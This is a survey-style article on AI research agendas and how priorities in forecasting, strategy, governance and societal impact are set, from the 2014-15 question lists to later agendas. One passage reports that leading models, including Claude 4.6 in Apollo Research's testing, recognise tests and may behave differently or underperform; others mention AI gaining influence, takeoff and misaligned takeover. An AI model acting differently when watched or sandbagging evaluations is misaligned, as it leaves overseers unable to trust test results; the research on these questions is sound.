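# Research priorities for AI forecasting, strategy and societal impact

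## What is being prioritised, and how a priority is set

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises more questions about the future than the people who study it have time or money to answer, such as how fast AI systems will improve, how governments and companies will respond, and what will happen to work. Since 2014, researchers, funders and institutes have published research agendas, which are lists of questions they want studied. Some agendas also rank the questions or include a procedure for ranking them. Such a procedure, called priority-setting, can be anything from one person's opinion to a survey of experts in several rounds.

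### Four kinds of question

AI forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach given capabilities or have given effects, and how likely each is. A typical question is when an AI system will be able to carry out a research project that takes a person a month. Before forecasters can answer in a way that somebody can later check, they have to decide whether the system must succeed every time or half the time, and whether a person may step in when it gets stuck. They call the event or quantity defined in this way the forecasting target.

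AI strategy research studies which actors, decisions and sequences of events will shape how advanced AI turns out, and what anyone could usefully do about it. One question is whether rival developers would slow down together if one of them proposed it. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, ask two versions of this question: how likely an arms race between the United States and China is, and whether the safety policies that AI companies adopt for themselves help those companies coordinate. Strategy research is closely related to, but distinct from, AI governance, which is the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. For example, an agreement to slow down would be part of governance, while strategy research would study whether it could hold.

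Research on societal impact examines how AI affects work, politics and daily life, including which jobs change first. Researchers can't determine these effects by testing AI systems alone, because the effects also depend on what employers, customers and regulators do with the systems.

Technical safety research is work on AI systems themselves, meant to make them behave as intended and to detect when they do not. One question is whether testers can tell when a model is deceiving them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading systems can already recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were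 not reliable evidence of how closely the model's behaviour matched what its makers intended.

These fields overlap. In *AI Governance*, an agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) assigns the technical questions of how AI is built to AI safety, and the institutions and contexts around it to governance, but the agenda has chapters on forecasting and on safety. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, also includes timelines (estimates of when advanced AI will arrive) in governance research. Casper and colleagues say policy research is out of scope, but devote one of their four main parts to "societal resilience", which includes responding to incidents and hardening society against misuse. A question can therefore appear on a safety list, a governance list or both, which affects any later count of how much work it received.

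### How the answers depend on each other

A funder's ranking of two safety projects can change with its forecast of AI progress, even if it learns nothing new about either project. Suppose the funder can pay for either a tool for monitoring AI systems, which would be ready within a year, or a theoretical programme that needs ten years. If AI will be doing month-long research projects in three years, the theory will arrive seven years late, unless AI systems speed it up. If AI won't be doing such projects for twenty years, the theory may well be the better choice.

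Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning should go. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, separate choices that depend on when advanced AI arrives from choices that make sense whenever it arrives. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on advanced AI coming soon, and the case for waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it coming late. The ability to evaluate AI systems is useful either way. The more of a funder's options are useful on any timeline, the less the forecast affects how the funder ranks them.

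Technical safety research also influences strategy. *AI Governance* sets out a range of views on how much making advanced AI safe would add to the cost of developing it: 1 to 10 per cent on the easy view, 10 to 100 per cent on the medium view, and more than 100 per cent, possibly far more, on the hard view. Suppose a system costs 100 to develop. If safety adds 5 per cent, a careful company spends 105 where a careless rival spends 100, and it can probably afford to be careful alone. If safety adds 150 per cent, the careful company spends 250 and falls behind unless its rivals pay as well, so agreement between rivals becomes close to a precondition for safety. A laboratory result that moved expert opinion from one end of this scale to the other would therefore change what a strategist should expect companies to do, even if the result was purely technical. In the middle of the scale, the agenda's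 answer depends on whether markets already reward safety, whether they will after a few accidents, or whether profit, power and overconfidence will continue to discourage it.

Apollo's finding affects strategy in a similar way. Two rival companies might agree to stop as soon as either one's model shows a dangerous ability in testing. If models can recognise the test and underperform, neither company can rely on the other's results or its own.

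Better safety techniques do not necessarily make the world safer. For example, if a new technique halved the risk of an accident at any given speed of development, but developers responded by speeding up to a pace that would have tripled the risk without it, the risk would rise to one and a half times its old level. The value of the safety research therefore depends on how developers would respond, which is a question about strategy. GovAI, the research institute that Dafoe founded, offers a web tool for exploring the trade-off between safety and performance when developers compete.

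Competition also affects how much safety work gets done. Dafoe argues that the danger from superhuman systems with the wrong goals is probably much greater if companies and countries are racing, because safety measures plausibly take time and resources that racing developers are short of.

Forecasts depend on the decisions they are supposed to inform. If rivals slow down together, the month-long research project arrives later. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how the date would change if investment or diplomatic conditions were different. They also point out that a forecast can affect what it predicts, since a prediction of rapid progress attracts money and talent that may bring that progress about. They cite Moore's Law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as a shared plan.

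Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a forecast might date: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widespread products use it; and when it measurably affects society. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, so that delay is not a reliable guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. If AI does eliminate jobs quickly, public opposition or regulation could slow development, which would change the capability forecast.

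### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who set research priorities usually use three criteria, which Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* defines. Importance is the scale of the problem, or how much better the world would be if it were solved. Tractability, which some studies call feasibility, is how solvable the problem is. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives.

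The criteria were designed for choosing between causes, such as diseases or global risks. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed them around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave them a quantitative form, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted. Importance is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved, and tractability is the per cent solved for each per cent of extra resources. Neglectedness is defined so that multiplying the three gives an estimate of what extra effort would achieve.

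*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve. A doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow. Neglectedness matters because doubling a crowded field takes more resources. Ten new researchers would double a field of ten people but add only one per cent to a field of a thousand.

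This scheme suits research questions less well than diseases. It is unclear what it would mean to answer 30 per cent of a question such as whether rivals would slow down together. An answer also does no good until somebody acts on it. Experts who rate a question's importance are therefore guessing how research would lead to an answer, the answer to a decision, and the decision to an outcome. Two experts can give the same rating for quite different reasons.

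The criteria also overlap, and *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes how this can lead to counting one observation three times. Suppose hardly anyone has studied coordination between AI developers. The topic scores well on neglectedness for that reason, but also on importance, because the problem is still serious after receiving so little attention, and on tractability, because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches.

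### Why a list is not yet a ranking

A research agenda can list good questions without comparing them. In his preface, Dafoe warns readers not to expect strong advice on what to work on first, and calls the omission deliberate. He writes that he could advise a particular person, but that a community of researchers has a vast range of work to do, and its members should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight. That position is reasonable for someone recruiting to a young field, but less helpful to a foundation that can fund only three projects.

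Other lists apply a filter. Barnard and Robertson chose the questions that seemed most important to Barnard, borrowing some from other people's lists, and they disclose that neither had held a research post in AI governance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) selects 18 areas for their importance and cost-effectiveness. A funder who can afford only one of the 18 cannot tell from this filter alone which to choose.

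Ranking research questions requires a rule for weighing the criteria, and two defensible rules can produce opposite orders. Suppose experts give one question 9 out of 10 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another question 5 for each. The first ranks higher on importance alone, but multiplying the two ratings, as in the "promise score" of a 2025 expert survey, puts the second ahead by 25 to 18.

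Priorities also depend on the order in which questions can be tackled. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, an essay now marked as no longer endorsed, described AI strategy as held back by questions so entangled and poorly defined that few researchers could start on them. On that view, the best first step may be to untangle a question of modest importance because several larger ones depend on it. Scoring each question separately will not capture this dependence.

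### The kinds of evidence

People who set priorities, or later check whether those priorities were sensible, draw on eight kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

Written argument is the most common way to set a priority. It can show why an answer would matter and which assumptions the case rests on, but not how many informed people would accept those assumptions. Dafoe, for example, asks the reader to imagine a leading laboratory that believes it is 6 to 24 months away from superhuman abilities in strategically important areas. He draws his questions from what that laboratory and everyone around it would need to know. The questions follow naturally from the scenario, but researchers need another method to establish how likely the scenario is.

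In formal reasoning, researchers write their assumptions down as a model and work out the consequences. This can lead to surprising conclusions, for example that a safety technique raises the risk. The model shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot show that real developers behave like the ones in the model.

Three further kinds collect judgements from groups. A Delphi study is a survey in rounds, in which experts answer, see a summary of all the answers and then rate or revise. It can show which views experts still hold after seeing the other answers, but not whether those views are correct, and a different panel might have kept different ones. In a rating survey, experts score every item on the same scale. The scores give a ranking and a measure of disagreement, but they do not show whether the raters understood the items in the same way, and wording can matter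 a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. They attribute the 69-year gap partly to the framing of the questions and partly to a real difference between capability and deployment, and the medians alone do not show how much each contributes.

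A joint statement can show what people with different employers and governments are willing to endorse together, but not what each of them would put first, because drafting tends to remove disagreements. More than 100 participants from 13 countries took part in the Singapore meeting of May 2026, and Casper and colleagues revised the text through several rounds of comments to state points of broad consensus. An open letter, such as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), requires even less agreement, because signatories need only agree with a page of text.

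A value-of-information estimate measures how much a belief or decision is expected to improve if a question is answered. Researchers can use it to compare very different questions in one unit and to identify interesting questions whose answers wouldn't help with a decision. For example, if a funder would back the same project whatever the date of AGI, knowing the date has no value for that choice. The estimate cannot be more reliable than the probabilities and payoffs used to calculate it.

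The two remaining kinds are retrospective. Counts of papers and grants show where effort went and can reveal that a field ignored its own agenda. They cannot show that the neglected work deserved more effort, and they depend on how the fields are defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) has to define "safety" and "ethics" before it can analyse how far apart the two literatures are, and other definitions could change the result.

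Scored forecasts compare past predictions with what happened, so they can show who was accurate and on what sort of question. They are much weaker evidence about outcomes still to come. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found no resolved forecasts of AGI on which to judge anyone, and they doubt that skill at short-term, well-specified questions carries over to long-term, vague ones. This is a problem for AI because the agendas often put long-term, vague questions at the top.

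## The question lists of 2014 and 2015

A fairly small group of people wrote the early lists of questions about AI's future. Many of them commented on each other's drafts, and at least one question was copied word for word from one list to another.

### A book, a reading group and a list of projects

Much of this work began with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked what would follow if people built AI systems smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book as a study of the risks such technologies may pose to human civilisation. Bostrom explores many ways the future might go rather than setting out a research agenda, and according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he cannot help being somewhat agnostic about which will happen. That post, from September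 2014, introduced one week's reading for an online group working through the book and ended with projects for anyone who wanted to find out more.

The post also shows how little anyone knew about when human-level AI would arrive. In the surveys Bostrom reported, the median AI researcher gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The economist Robin Hanson had asked researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a fraction of the distance that remained, and 5 per cent was a common answer. Based on Hanson's results, the post puts the wait at about 200 years, though a steady 5 per cent every twenty years would make it nearer 400. Either wait would end long after 2040, so one of the post's suggested projects was to repeat Hanson's survey with more people and explain the gap.

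Some of the post's other suggestions came from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the mathematics of AI safety. In 2014 he compiled a list of strategic research projects. The post doesn't mark which ideas are his, but its suggestions include a Delphi study of the likely effects of AGI and a set of signposts for policymakers. Signposts would be observable signs of which of Bostrom's scenarios the world was moving towards, such as whether a given event had happened by 2030.

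A line on a list is little help to a researcher new to the subject, so Muehlhauser also wrote longer instructions with Katja Grace, a MIRI researcher. *Project guide* explains how to compile the concrete ways in which an AI that outperformed people in every economic role could gain influence over world affairs. The researcher should collect ideas from experts and fiction, work out which are plausible and safe to publish, and write those up for one of five suggested journals. Grace and Muehlhauser argue that knowing the routes to power should make it easier to block them, and that people are likely to take AI risk more seriously when they can picture it. The second reason would hold even if the project taught experts nothing new.

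Grace and Muehlhauser admit they have no strong reasons to think their methods are the best. Still, their guide covers who should do the work, how to do it, and how the result would be useful, which is more than most entries on the later lists offer. It gives no reason for doing this project before any other.

### The open letter and the priorities paper

The best-known document of the period is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2015, which recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the machine-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The institute's page shows 11,251 signatures, although the text below still says "over 8,000". The letter contains no research questions of its own. For those it refers the reader to an attachment, a priorities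 paper that carries the date 23 January 2015. (The page now dates the letter itself to 28 October, nine months after its attachment.)

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drafted the Future of Life Institute's priorities paper with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Its short-term half begins with economics, then turns to law and ethics, with questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, and how AI surveillance fits with a right to privacy. The rest of that half is computer science under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted. Security means keeping out people who would manipulate the system, and control means keeping meaningful human authority over it once it is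 running.

An example the paper takes from Russell's textbook shows the difference between verification and validity. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its container, so it keeps dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct even though the floor would stay dirty.

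The paper's long-term half covers the same four headings for much more capable systems. It contains very little about forecasting. The first item under economics is when, and in what order, jobs will become automated. A question about autonomous weapons mentions the "technical realities and forecasts" that should inform decisions about them. Near the end, the section on control briefly mentions that useful research could include "theoretical and forecasting work" on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. None of the questions is about when general AI will arrive.

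Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that the case for safety research does not depend on knowing when such systems will be built. They wrote that few people would claim with great confidence that the chance of building them is negligible, since confident denials have been wrong before. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. A small chance of success is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire.

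That works as an argument for spending some money, but it doesn't help much with dividing the money between quick and slow projects, because the right split depends on the date. Both examples are also of people who were too pessimistic about a technology. Optimists have been wrong too, and the institute's longer document includes a question about them.

### What the longer survey adds

That document is *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The letter mentions only the priorities paper, but the survey reprints much of that paper, credits its three drafters, and is written for people who might apply to the institute for grants. It has 27 pages before the references, compared with the paper's eight. Its technical chapters draw on MIRI's technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, for problems such as how a system that rewrites its own code could verify that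 the new version is sound. The survey also draws on Muehlhauser's list of strategic projects.

The survey's two new chapters are a four-page one on forecasting and a single page on policy and collaboration. The forecasting chapter lists seven ways to make a forecast:

- surveys of experts
- prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities
- structured group methods such as Delphi studies
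- complex models
- extrapolation from past trends
- analogy with other historical developments
- combinations of forecasts from different methods or about related quantities

The chapter doesn't judge which of the listed methods is best, but it proposes ways to find out. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, was already running forecasting tournaments, and the Good Judgment Project team kept winning one of them. Researchers learned about short-term forecasting from those tournaments. The chapter proposes similar contests with horizons of five and ten years, to see whether the same things make forecasters accurate over longer periods. It also cites a study by the Tauri Group, a think tank, which checked more than 1,000 old technology forecasts and compared their accuracy by method, source and time frame. It suggests doing the same for twelve other bodies of prediction, from academic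 journals to the books of Alvin Toffler and Ray Kurzweil. Old forecasts can be checked without waiting ten years for the results.

### Technologies, scenarios, public response and rates of progress

Before its questions on AI progress, the survey lists some quantities to forecast: the researchers and money going into AI and its applications, developments in related fields such as neuroscience, and shifts of research between countries or from universities to companies and the military. The questions fall into four groups.

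The questions on technologies concern which kinds of AI are most likely to lead to general AI, and which capabilities would be necessary or sufficient for it. The survey was also meant to identify pairs of fields in which success in one would bring rapid progress in the other.

The group on scenarios includes questions about what would make researchers more or less willing to work on general AI, how the world's computing power is distributed, and how large a project it would take to build general AI once the scientific ideas existed. Another question is how large an innovative project can grow before outsiders learn of it. The survey suggests studying the Manhattan Project, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the Stuxnet computer worm and several others. All of these secrets came out, so they provide little evidence of how often secrets are kept, though the survey also includes the question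 of whether there could be large projects nobody knows about.

Questions on public response are mostly about governments: what would lead them to ban or nationalise AI projects, what happens when one country restricts a technology while others keep investing, and when countries manage to build something together, as they did with Concorde and the International Space Station. Others are about what causes public panic over a technology, what would make people take AI safety seriously, and how much warning there will be before general AI.

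The last group of questions, on rates of progress, has the most data behind it. In 2013, Grace studied six areas of computing and found that better algorithms contributed nearly as much to progress as better hardware. If that is typical, slower improvement in computer chips would slow AI progress without stopping it. The survey recommends more work on what such gains mean for the economy, and on what else makes researchers more productive, from new ways of collaborating to brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement.

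The groups mix questions of very different scope. "How will governments respond?" could occupy a whole institute, while "How will the public react to self-driving taxis?" might need only one good opinion poll once the taxis are in use. Few of the questions are precise enough yet to be used as forecasting targets.

### Takeoff, rival projects and brain emulation

The survey uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI that can do AI research to superintelligence. How fast takeoff would happen is a separate question from when it would start. One way to study its speed is to compare it with earlier accelerations, such as the evolution of early human brains or the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Another is to list the ways an AI system could improve besides rewriting its software. It might earn money, seize computers or manufacture them, and researchers could forecast the particular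 technologies each route needs.

A third approach is to measure the effect of additional thinking. A faster AI system can do more thinking in sequence, and many copies of a system can do more in parallel, but the two may not be equally valuable. For evidence, the survey cites data that Grace and Paul Christiano had gathered on how long mathematical conjectures stay open. The times seemed to follow an exponential distribution with a half-life of about 100 years. If so, an open conjecture has roughly a 0.7 per cent chance of being settled in any given year, however long it has already been open.

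If the number of mathematicians had grown tenfold while that yearly chance stayed the same, extra people working in parallel would seem to add little. That would count against a very fast takeoff driven by thousands of copies of one system. But the extra mathematicians may have worked on other problems, and the survey offers the data only as a possible starting point.

A takeoff is multipolar if several projects go through it at the same time and unipolar if only one does. According to the survey, the multipolar kind is more likely if takeoff is slow, if tools and ideas are widely shared, and if developers don't need specialised hardware that only some of them can get. Researchers already disagreed about whether a multipolar takeoff would be safer. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had proposed that competitors would take more risks because none wants to lose, while Owen Cotton-Barratt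 and Toby Ord had suggested that a balance of power could let rivals cooperate and monitor each other. The survey records both views and asks which multipolar situations would collapse into unipolar ones, or the reverse.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, held a workshop on this subject on 26 January 2015. Its *List of multipolar research projects* collects 31 suggestions under three headings: how a multipolar situation might come about, what it would be like, and how to keep it safe. The first heading includes a plan to study ordinary software companies, including how far ahead the leading team tends to be and how often the lead changes. Under the second, the participants asked whether people who own capital could keep it through a period that felt like aeons to much faster AI minds, and proposed studying past expropriations. They also asked whether one vote per person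 could survive if anyone with money could quickly use it to create new agents. The third heading includes the question of why people so rarely build secure computer systems even though they know how.

The list marks a project "concrete" if it probably already has specific questions and a feasible method. Seven of the nine projects on how a multipolar situation would arise have the mark, but only one of the thirteen on what it would be like does, along with two parts of another. So the workshop had many workable ideas about the causes of such a world but few about its consequences, which determine whether anyone should want it. The mark is close to a tractability rating, but AI Impacts says the list is meant to be inclusive, not prioritised. Grace (2015) announced the list that February in *Multipolar research questions*, hoping it would inspire applicants for the Future of Life Institute's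 new grants.

The survey's forecasting chapter closes with questions about whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. One is whether the first working emulation will copy low-level detail without much understanding of it, or will depend on an advanced science of how the brain computes. The second path may be hard to follow without first producing neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Emulation may therefore not arrive much before another kind of AI that has no human values copied into it. The last question is whether modified emulations could become safe superintelligences.

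### Judging policies, and preparing for automation

Both Future of Life Institute documents give the same six criteria for a policy on AI: whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether anyone can enforce the policy, whether it reduces risk, whether it avoids stifling useful technology, whether governments or companies will adopt it, and whether it can adapt as circumstances change. The survey adds that adoption is more likely when a policy benefits the people whose support it needs and when its merits are easy to explain to decision-makers.

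The six criteria can conflict. A voluntary code for AI companies would be easy to adopt but hard to enforce, and the reverse might be true of a licence for every large project. Neither document weights the criteria, so two analysts could apply them all carefully and still recommend opposite policies.

The priorities paper has four items on employment, which the survey expands into sixteen numbered questions. These include how long workers displaced by earlier machines took to find new jobs, whether the losses clustered in particular places and industries, and whether there is any reason to expect AI to break the pattern of past centuries. Another is how far ahead anyone can tell that an industry will be largely automated, which could be twenty years, ten, six months, or not at all. The answer limits what a government can do, since six months' notice is too short for most retraining.

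Other questions concern effects beyond lost wages. Unemployment is closely linked to unhappiness and isolation, yet some groups have lived without needing to work, such as aristocrats in the past and many citizens of Qatar today. One question in the survey is what allowed some of those groups to flourish. Others are why software industries tend towards a single winner and whether antitrust law could cope.

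On employment, the shorter paper is more specific than the survey about remedies. It calls for research on the pros and cons of apprenticeships, labor-intensive infrastructure projects, a basic income and changes to the minimum wage, none of which appear in the survey's employment questions. Both documents place employment in the short term and general AI in the long term, and none of the survey's sixteen questions is about what happens to jobs if general AI arrives.

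### How forecasting was meant to help safety

The survey treats forecasting largely as an aid to technical work. Its clearest example is formal verification, where whether a computer scientist should work on proofs or on finding bugs depends partly on a forecast. Mathematical proof might be the best way to make a superintelligent system reliable, but such a system could arrive while proof is still too expensive for the teams closest to building it. In that case, researchers would do more good by looking for the most dangerous ordinary bugs, such as numerical errors that stay hidden in testing and appear only after a program has run for long enough.

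In its discussion of tripwires, which are mechanisms that detect dangerous behaviour and shut a system down, the survey also asks what emergency plan an organisation or a country should have if general AI appears imminent, and when such a plan is worth writing. The forecasting chapter opens by asking how competently civilisations have handled comparable problems. It also asks whether most early AI scientists really expected success soon and, if so, why they published so little about safety. The answers might show how seriously today's scientists will take safety.

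*Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* is a post announcing a separate introduction for students. It places forecasting and technical work in one field, which it divides into technical foresight, strategy and system design. There was some precedent for forecasting an intelligence explosion without believing in one. AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, convened a panel in 2008 and 2009 that was sceptical of the idea overall, but some members still wanted research to define it better.

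### How the questions were chosen

Three people drafted the Future of Life Institute's priorities paper, two more gave major input, and 17 named commenters and "many others" gave feedback. The survey names five people who contributed lists of projects and 29 who gave feedback. Neither document explains how suggestions were chosen or what happened to those left out. Neither scores the questions or says what their order means. The closest thing to a selection rule is in the survey's introduction, which describes the topics as those "we think will be most useful to do now".

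The paper says three times that its examples are not exhaustive. The survey says that some of its questions will prove less useful or timely than others, that important ones are missing, and that its authors will try to publish updated versions. Leaving the lists open and unranked made sense for an open call for proposals, since a ranking might have put off an applicant with a good idea that nobody had listed, but it was less useful to the people who had to choose between the applications.

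In the comments under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a reader doubted that AI researchers were the right people to predict AI's effects. The reader recalled a complaint that nearly all the experts at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA knew the science, though many of the questions were about harm to society. Wide consultation helped the paper with this weakness. Its commenters included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Ryan Calo, and its questions on wages and liability probably benefited.

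Consultation is weaker evidence that the questions were the right ones, because the same people were involved in several of the documents. Muehlhauser compiled the strategic list, ran the institute that produced the technical agenda, and commented on both the paper and the survey. Grace commented on the survey, and her studies supplied some of its data. The question about what early AI scientists believed appears in the same words in the reading group's post of September 2014 and in the survey. Counting how many early lists include a question therefore overstates how many people independently thought it important.

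## Later agendas for strategy, governance and the economy

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 survey had only one page on policy and collaboration. Dafoe published an agenda devoted to those subjects in 2018, and several larger ones have followed. These later agendas usually start from a definite view of how fast AI will improve and what could go wrong, and many of their questions make sense only if that view is right.

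### Dafoe's three clusters

Dafoe divides AI governance into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compares them to building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which the planners need to know. AI politics is like the different aims of developers, residents and businesses, who may harm each other in pursuing them. Ideal governance is like a master plan that all these people might agree on.

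On the technical landscape, Dafoe asks whether outsiders could tell that an AI system is safe without inspecting it intrusively. International agreements may depend on the answer, because each country will want to check on the others. On politics, he asks when a government would take control of AI research, and whether it matters if the leading developer is far ahead, is in China or the United States, or has scientists in charge. On ideal governance, he asks what institutions could assure powerful countries that a long-term plan would serve their interests. He argues that such assurances would make rivals more willing to cooperate now, and he wants the important principles in place while the stakes are still fairly low.

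Slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) add a fourth cluster, policy, which means turning long-term goals into near-term actions. This fills a gap, since a researcher could answer all the questions above without recommending what any government should do this year.

Dafoe concentrates on extreme risks, partly because his intended readers care most about them and partly because markets are less likely to deal with them. He names four: dictatorships that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong goals, and competition so intense that everyone gives up what they value to keep pace. Only the third requires AI systems to disobey their owners. That helps explain why only one of the agenda's nine chapters covers technical safety, even though Dafoe takes this risk seriously.

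He leaves open how fast AI will progress, but puts that question first because the value of answering some of the others depends on it. If AI systems suddenly improved at almost everything, research on which capabilities will arrive first would be largely wasted.

This could happen, for example, through what Dafoe calls an overhang, a reserve of one input that goes unused until another increases. Suppose a system's capability equals the smallest of three inputs: ideas, data and computing power. If data and computing power are both at 10 and ideas are at 1, capability is 1. A breakthrough that raises ideas to 10 raises capability to 10 at once. Measuring such reserves is therefore useful, because it can show that a jump is possible when tracking capability alone would give no warning.

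Dafoe describes how to recognise a good question, though he doesn't rank the questions. A question is more likely to be tractable if the researcher has a well-defined method, can study it in isolation, or can reduce it to matters of fact. It is more likely to be neglected if answering it wouldn't directly add to anyone's profit or power. His simplest advice is to start with whichever question grabs you and work furiously.

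### Four ways governments might respond

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists about 400 questions and starts from much more definite assumptions. MIRI has moved from technical research towards policy since 2023. The team expects AI systems to greatly surpass people in every strategically relevant activity, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s. It believes that nobody knows how to control such systems and that the present course will probably lead to human extinction. The team groups its questions by four ways governments might respond.

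In the first scenario, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. They eventually use it to halt work on the most advanced systems, perhaps for decades. The most useful question is whether anyone could enforce the halt. The team asks which computers inspectors would need to monitor, how governments could use controls on specialised chips, and what else governments could control besides computing power and security.

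The second scenario is a national project, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development. Its success depends on whether the US lead is large enough to use and whether the project notices danger in time. Research questions include how to measure the lead, how the project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, and which safety research it should hand to AI systems once they can do it.

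In the third, "Light-Touch", private companies continue to lead with limited government intervention. The team asks what governments should be able to see inside those companies, which dangerous capabilities a government would want to control alone, and how developers could protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft.

The fourth scenario is a standoff in which countries slow each other's progress by threatening sabotage. It works only if security at the leading projects is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. The team therefore asks whether real projects would fall within that narrow range. Research that helps in one scenario can also do harm in another. A very good answer to the question about protecting weights would make the light-touch world safer, but could break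 the standoff by keeping rival governments out.

The team rates the danger in each scenario as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

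The halt is rated at least as safe as every alternative on all four risks, so it ranks first however the risks are weighted. But each scenario is rated as if it had already come about. The team lists difficulty and delayed benefits as drawbacks of a halt but rates neither. If an attempted halt had a 5 per cent chance of success and used up time that could have made a national project safer, a funder could accept every rating and still fund something else.

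Some of the questions depend heavily on the team's view of the danger, such as "How do we get buy-in for an Off Switch?", which is meant for people who already want one. The agenda has a separate group of questions that are useful to almost anyone, including how much computing hardware exists and how the cost of running trained models is changing. Even a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely might want governments to be able to stop a project that was helping terrorists. The team admits that many of its questions are still one or two steps away from being well-defined research projects.

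### Problems that would remain if alignment were solved

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is only one of many problems that advanced AI would bring. If AI sped up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years, people would have to make many important and hard-to-reverse decisions quickly. The paper's examples include decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

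Faster progress would give governments less time to respond to new technologies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, thirty years after the discovery of fission. If a century of progress took five years, the equivalent period would be eighteen months. Governments would not negotiate twenty times faster just because research had sped up, so it helps to do some of the thinking beforehand.

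*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* opens by claiming there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological development even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly, because AI research effort could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Their argument does not require AI systems to redesign themselves.

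The argument depends on AI taking over most of what human researchers do. Suppose AI made nine-tenths of research almost instantaneous, but the remaining tenth, such as waiting for a clinical trial to finish, took as long as before. Research could then go at most ten times faster, so a century of progress would take at least ten years. That would still be very fast, but governments would have twice as long to respond as in the five-year case.

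Some of these questions depend more than others on how fast AI is assumed to progress. How to prevent a few people from using AI to seize power is worth studying even if progress is slow. Rules for dividing up resources beyond Earth can probably wait, unless the technology to reach them arrives unusually soon.

There is also a reason to put alignment first, which is that if a misaligned superintelligence takes over, nobody will be able to govern space or protect digital beings. That makes alignment more important, but the next researcher might still do more good elsewhere, since some of the other problems may be far more neglected. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people cannot leave all of these problems for later AI systems to solve, which affects the order in which to work on them.

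### How far AI could go beyond human level

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from AGI, the point where many forecasts end. It informally describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. Most of the report's contributors, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind.

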